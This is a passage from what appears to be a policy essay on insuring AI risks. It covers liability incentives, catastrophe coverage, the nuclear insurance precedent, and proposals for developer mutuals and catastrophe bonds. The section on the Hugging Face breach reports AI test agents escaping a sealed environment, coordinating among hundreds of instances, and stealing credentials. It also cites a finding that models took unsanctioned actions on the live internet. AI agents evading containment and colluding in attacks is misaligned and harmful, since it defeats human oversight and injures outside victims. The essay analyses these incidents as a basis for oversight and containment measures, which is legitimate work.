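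Car insurance differs by type in the same way. Insurance for a driver's own injuries rewards buying a heavy vehicle, which protects its occupants but does more damage to everyone else in a crash. Liability insurance rewards buying a lighter one. Similarly, a property insurer would test a warehouse's AI-controlled forklifts for collisions with shelves but would have little reason to test whether they stop for people.

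### Useful AI that insurers refuse to cover

An insurer can also demand too much caution, because it pays for an AI system's mistakes and receives none of the benefits beyond its premium. Suppose an AI system for rural clinics prevents $20 million of harm to patients each year and causes $2 million of harm, all of which leads to claims. The insurer is unsure of the risk and asks for an annual premium of $5 million. The clinics earn only $3 million a year from the system, so they switch it off, and their patients are $18 million a year worse off.

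CSIS fears this outcome. It argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited, and notes that some AI lawsuits run into the billions, far beyond the limits of the largest AI insurance policies.

In 1976 American officials expected an epidemic of swine flu and planned to vaccinate the whole population. Insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over injuries. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and several hundred developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came. The insurers had been right to worry about side effects, but their refusal could have led to many deaths in a real epidemic.

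Customers can often pay for coverage out of what a useful product earns them. In the example, the clinics can't, because most of the benefit goes to patients. An insurer that also covered the clinics' doctors would get some of the benefit, since each misdiagnosis the AI prevented would mean one fewer possible malpractice claim. That insurer could charge less than one that covered only the software.

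### Rules from unelected companies

Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most people can't buy a home without a mortgage, and can't get the mortgage without home insurance. Insurers also control access to driving and to some professions. After the urban riots of the 1960s, they refused to cover many city neighbourhoods. A federal advisory panel concluded in 1968 that "communities without insurance are communities without hope", and Congress encouraged states to set up insurance pools for property that private insurers rejected.

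An AI insurer could decide for everyone which questions a chatbot will answer. One that pays defamation claims might refuse to cover a news chatbot unless it declines all questions about accusations against living people. That would prevent some false accusations, but it would also keep users from getting answers about a senator's corruption trial. The insurer would have no reason to weigh that loss, and voters could not remove the insurer.

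CSIS shares the worry about accountability but argues that legislation often arrives too late or not at all. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s and passed rules for only a few sectors, while insurers asked companies about their security every year. Competition also gives customers some protection, because a publisher that dislikes one insurer's rule can try another insurer. Competition helps less if every insurer uses the same standard form.

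### Airbags

Insurers' interests matched the public's much more closely in the campaign for airbags. In the late 1970s the US government required new cars to have passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration tried to cancel the rule, and insurers sued to keep it, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Air Bags* recounts. They won in the Supreme Court in 1983. The government then offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws, according to *The Air Bag/Seat Belt Controversy*.

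Insurers argued that airbags would save lives. FEE, a free-market foundation, adds that airbags would save insurers millions of dollars in claims. Both can be true, and drivers in crashes benefit whatever the insurers' motive. Insurers had a strong financial interest in airbags because crash injuries lead to claims quickly and usually have an obvious cause.

Insurers were less eager to promise lower prices. The trade association NAII (1989) supported a seat-belt bill in Alaska but opposed its compulsory premium cut, arguing that rates should follow actual losses and that medical costs were rising. This is a legitimate actuarial argument, but it also suited insurers, who would keep any savings until competition or regulators forced prices down.

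But car buyers paid for the airbags, so insurers had a reason to support airbags even if they cost more than they were worth. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) found that the benefits of automatic seat belts far exceeded their costs, while the results for airbags were much more mixed. An AI insurer might likewise favour an expensive test that its customers have to pay for.

Airbags' effect on safety was also less simple than the insurers' campaign suggested. The federal road safety agency estimated that airbags would save 3,200 lives a year once every car had them, but airbags had killed 105 people by June 1998, 61 of them children, according to the Mercatus Center (1998). Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) describes a study by Steven Peterson and colleagues in which cars with airbags had more injury and collision claims than cars without them. Peterson attributes this to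 drivers feeling safer and driving more aggressively, but aggressive drivers may also have been more likely to choose cars with airbags.

Insurers were only partly responsible for the spread of airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard how airbags had performed in real crashes.

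### Matching remedies to problems

No single reform would bring insurers' interests into line with the public's, because the conflicts have different causes.

| Problem | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without liability | Strict liability, or direct regulation if nobody can sue | Strict liability still requires proof of the cause |
| Less liability without less harm | Duties to report accidents and their causes | Companies may investigate less thoroughly |
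| Harm that surfaces late | Coverage that continues after the policy ends, and a duty to keep records | Distant claims have little effect on today's price |
| Low standards | Strict liability | Larger premiums may drive out useful products |
| Property before life | Compulsory coverage for injuries, and seats for workers on standards bodies | Industry members can outvote them |
| Excessive caution | Government compensation or reinsurance | Taxpayers bear the risk |
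| Unelected rule-makers | Public seats on standards bodies, and a public vote before a standard becomes law | Slower updates |

Under strict liability, following a lax industry standard is no defence. Strict liability would also help some victims who can prove what caused their injury but not that the company was careless. If it raised the expected award against Medlow from $5 million to $7 million, testing would cut the premium by $140,000. Medlow would then test, but strict liability would still not help the river.

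*Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could do this but note that courts rarely extend strict liability to new activities. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

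If reports are required, the people who write them need some protection. American aviation law offers a model. Victims of a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let an investigator recommend a fix without giving the victim's lawyer a finding of fault to use in court, and the AI agent's logs would remain available as evidence.

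Direct regulation is the only remedy in the table that covers harms such as election interference, where no one person has a large enough claim to sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one. A rule requiring Medlow to test would be worth $80,000 a year even if no court awarded damages, but officials would first have to know that the testing halves the risk. Insurers could supply some of the evidence for this from their claims records, but not for harms that never lead to an insurance claim.

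## Insurance for catastrophic losses from frontier AI

After an AI catastrophe, thousands of victims might have good evidence and a clear right to sue, but their losses might be far more than any insurer could pay. The companies that build the most capable models have trouble insuring even much smaller losses.

### What developers carry

OpenAI has coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and is using its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's coverage, says insurers do not yet have enough capacity for companies like these.

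Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can save tax and buy reinsurance, but the parent still bears any loss that isn't reinsured. The captive's managers are also in a poor position to tell the parent that a new model is too dangerous to insure.

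Trout estimated the most coverage that such companies could buy. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions of dollars. Companies that combine several policies reach no more than about $20 billion, which he treats as the limit of commercial insurability. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, but that money also backs their policies on all the homes, cars and factories they insure.

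Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft but could well bankrupt many of the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. By September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. Raising $20 billion would probably be easier for it now, unless the disaster behind the judgment had frightened investors away from the whole industry.

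Trout wants AI companies to be required to buy insurance mainly so that insurers will pay attention to rare disasters, which companies racing for customers tend to neglect. To his surprise, he concluded that the companies' lack of assets is a less important reason. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Weil gives more weight to the lack of assets, because he thinks the largest harms would greatly exceed what an AI company is worth.

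### Why the size of a catastrophe barely changes the premium

An insurer never pays more than the policy limit, so it has no reason to charge for losses above it. In a hypothetical example, a developer buys $2 billion of coverage and each year faces a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident and a 0.1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the accident and $2 million for the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would instead cost $1 trillion, the total expected harm rises from $510 million a year to just over $1 billion, but the insurer still expects to pay $12 million.

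This removes most of the discount for preventing catastrophes. Suppose better containment would cost $50 million a year and halve the chance of the $500 billion catastrophe. It would prevent an expected $250 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $1 million. With $20 billion of coverage, the insurer would save only $10 million. The limit would have to be $100 billion, five times Trout's maximum, for the insurer's savings to cover the cost.

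### The nuclear precedent

Utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made coverage compulsory, capped the owners' liability and promised federal money for losses above the private coverage. Insurers pooled what they were willing to risk, at first $60 million per plant, in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

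If an accident at one reactor caused $5 billion of harm to other people today, ANI would pay roughly the first $500 million under the owner's policy. The owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors would share the other $4.5 billion equally, at about $47 million per reactor. This shared charge, which Congress introduced in 1975, is now capped at about $160 million per reactor, so the whole system can pay roughly $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do for the remaining victims.

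The worst accidents would cost more than that. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion.

Trout reports that the surcharges ANI sets after its engineers' inspections correlate with the findings of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with the industry's own safety index. That is good evidence that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, although all three assessments may rely on some of the same information.

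Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended similar liability rules for AI. Only developers would be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless, and their liability would be capped by law. He argued that a cap weakens deterrence only slightly because a company cannot pay more than it owns anyway, and that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. But $200 billion is ten times what he now thinks insurers could cover, so most of the deterrence would depend on the developer's own assets.

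### Three Mile Island and INPO

ANI was already insuring and inspecting reactors when one partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Their inspections had not prevented the accident, though nobody knows how many other accidents there would have been without the inspections.

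Plant owners realized that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to cover their own losses, such as damage to a plant and the cost of replacement electricity. An owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now influence NEIL's premiums.

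Trout reports that scholars who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) found it very effective. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without another meltdown. Insurers' premiums at the time implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, or about ten over that period. Reactors have almost certainly become safer, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Every owner faced INPO and the stricter rules at the same time, so no comparison group isolates INPO's effect.

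INPO relies mostly on peer pressure but has sometimes needed federal help. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had already warned the company's managers, with little effect. It then took the unusual step of sharing its criticisms with the company's directors and the commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites research arguing that the constant threat of stricter federal rules keeps the industry's self-regulation working.

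He also sees the difference between ANI and NEIL as evidence that mutuals prevent losses better than stock insurers. The comparison is weak because NEIL, INPO and the new federal rules all arrived within a few years of each other. NEIL also differs from ANI in covering the owner's reactor, so it can lose heavily in a meltdown even if no radiation reaches the neighbours. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the neighbours received. An AI model that helps someone attack a power grid may do no damage to its developer's data centres, so a developers' mutual would need to guard against harm that falls entirely on outsiders.

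A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out.

### Four plans for AI developers

Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, with limits of about $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own themselves. His conversations with insurers suggest that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of such coverage, and that little would be available much above $500 million. At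 those rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow engineers from its members. If the developers refused, governments would force insurers to create a pool like ANI. He rejects a broader mandate with limits of around $100 million because insurers would spread their effort over many small risks and exclude catastrophes.

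Weil's compulsory policy would cover a developer's whole business and come up for renewal every year. The insurer would reassess the developer sooner if it began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) or found unexpected capabilities. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments. For larger losses, he suggests shared charges like those on nuclear reactor owners, with public money covering losses beyond that.

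The working paper *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. The pool is the hardest layer to justify, because recurring losses produce claims data and so commercial insurers are better equipped to handle them than the losses in the other two layers.

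The plan in AI Frontiers uses catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to spread the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and an AI developer would pay them 10 to 14 percent of it each year. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. An independent safety index would raise or lower each developer's rate.

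The main difficulty with catastrophe bonds is defining the catastrophe. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the event might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bonds could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments over who was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to prevent its own accidents.

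| Plan | Who pays | Who inspects | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developers, through a mutual or an insurers' pool | The mutual or pool | Losses above the limit of about $2 billion or more |
| Weil | The developer, then all developers, then possibly taxpayers | The insurer, or a testing firm it hires | Losses above the last layer |
| Stetler | Developers, then the federal government | Private insurers, under eligibility rules | Losses above the federal layer |
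| AI Frontiers | Developers pay investors, who bear the loss | Independent auditors who supply the safety index | At first, losses above $350–500 million and events outside the definition |

The clear advantage of catastrophe bonds is that the money is already in the fund when the disaster happens, but the amounts are small. An AI Frontiers article estimates that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is $70 million to $100 million per developer, less than OpenAI's reported coverage, although it also projects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Investors would also rely on the safety index, so developers should not be able to choose who rates them.

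### The breach of Hugging Face

Weil argues that insurance would also reduce uninsurable catastrophes, because many precautions prevent both large and small losses. He lists security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. His example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that controlled their network access and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20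 July. The agents stole credentials, but CSIS says they touched no customer data.

An insurer's audit could have caught some of this beforehand. The test plan would have shown that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and was relying on containment. Even without knowing about the flaw, the insurer could have asked what would happen if containment failed, and insisted on a second barrier or a test environment with no route to the internet. It could also have staged a harmless escape to see whether anyone noticed. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents.

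An auditor would probably have missed the flaw, as OpenAI did. The auditor would also have struggled to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, because finding out would have required a test much like the one that went wrong.

It is less clear that an insurer would have inspected the test. OpenAI reportedly had insurance at the time, but the CSIS account does not mention an insurer doing so. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. A claim of that size would interest an insurer, but Anthropic's copyright settlement cost 15 times as much. An insurer that follows the largest claims might therefore inspect a developer's training data before its containment, even though paying for the books used in training would not stop an agent from escaping.

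Weil's argument is therefore convincing for escaped agents and stolen models, but much weaker for misuse. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon through an ordinary account does not need to break containment. Screening users might prevent that, but insurers would see few small claims that would give them a reason to require it.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that the developer's practices could have caused. Careless developers would then pay before any catastrophe happened. In states that restrict insurance for punitive damages, the developer might have to pay the award from its own funds.

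CSIS says insurers have responded to these incidents with more exclusions. However, its main example came the day before the attack began, when Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. The incidents did expose a gap in existing policies. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If a "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

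In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Without waiting for a disaster, insurers could compare how often different developers' models do this, but they would need access to the models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in June that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

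### A mutual with five members

Suppose five developers form Trout's mutual and each pays $150 million a year. The mutual would collect $750 million a year, so a $2 billion claim would use up more than two and a half years of premiums. Its members would therefore have to supply capital at the start, buy reinsurance or promise to pay more after an accident. They might struggle to keep that promise after a catastrophe, because AI Frontiers predicts that AI share prices would fall sharply, making it harder for every member to raise money.

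Having so few developers would also give each a stronger reason to watch the others. Each reactor bears only about 1 percent of a shared nuclear loss, whereas each of five developers would bear 20 percent. Trout points out, however, that nuclear plant owners had faced shared charges like those Weil proposes since 1975 but did not set up an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. He thinks premiums paid in advance would do more to get developers to cooperate.

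A compulsory mutual could force a developer to stop work by refusing to cover it, and the developer's competitors would own the mutual. The developer would therefore need a right to appeal to a regulator.

CSIS adds that the nuclear system covers about a hundred reactors at known sites with a single regulator, while a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. It would be hard to certify which of those losses belonged to the same catastrophe. This is a stronger objection to insuring every business that uses AI than to insuring the developers, who are few and easy to identify. Victims would still have to show that a particular developer's model caused their losses.

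### Events that insurers have not imagined

Trout accepts that insurers handle unforeseen dangers poorly. Before the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

Insurers cope better with dangers they have recognized, even if they cannot measure them precisely. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government.

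That would be cheap and probably worthwhile, but life insurers succeeded by setting aside enough money to pay the claims, not by making the pandemic less likely. An AI insurer could likewise price a catastrophe well enough to survive it without knowing how to prevent it.

### Bailouts and public regulation

Developers may also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them. Trout thinks a rescue is increasingly likely as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security, though he notes that a disaster could instead lead to a crackdown, as it did for nuclear power. Insurance does not solve this problem for losses above the policy limit.

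A federal backstop could make the problem worse by guaranteeing a rescue that is now only a possibility. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Weil and CSIS both cite as a model, charges insurers nothing in advance for federal protection. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but introduce it in stages.

Trout proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. In the earlier example, the government would cover the $498 billion above the policy limit, and a fair premium would be $498 million a year. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would save the developer $249 million a year, far more than the $50 million cost of the containment. A federal premium could therefore provide the discount that private insurers cannot. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and how much the containment reduced it, which requires the expertise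 that private insurers were supposed to supply.

This is one reason to worry that insurers' inspections could crowd out public regulation. If governments left the technical work to a mutual, they might never hire enough experts of their own. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, as in the nuclear industry. But that industry has a strong public regulator, and INPO's influence depended partly on the commission's power to close a plant.

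INPO also usually keeps its safety index private. Secrecy may make plant owners more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. Weil's disclosure duty could correct this in an AI mutual without making every report public. The mutual could send its full assessments to a regulator that has engineers able to question them and the authority to stop a dangerous test while the developer's policy is still in force.
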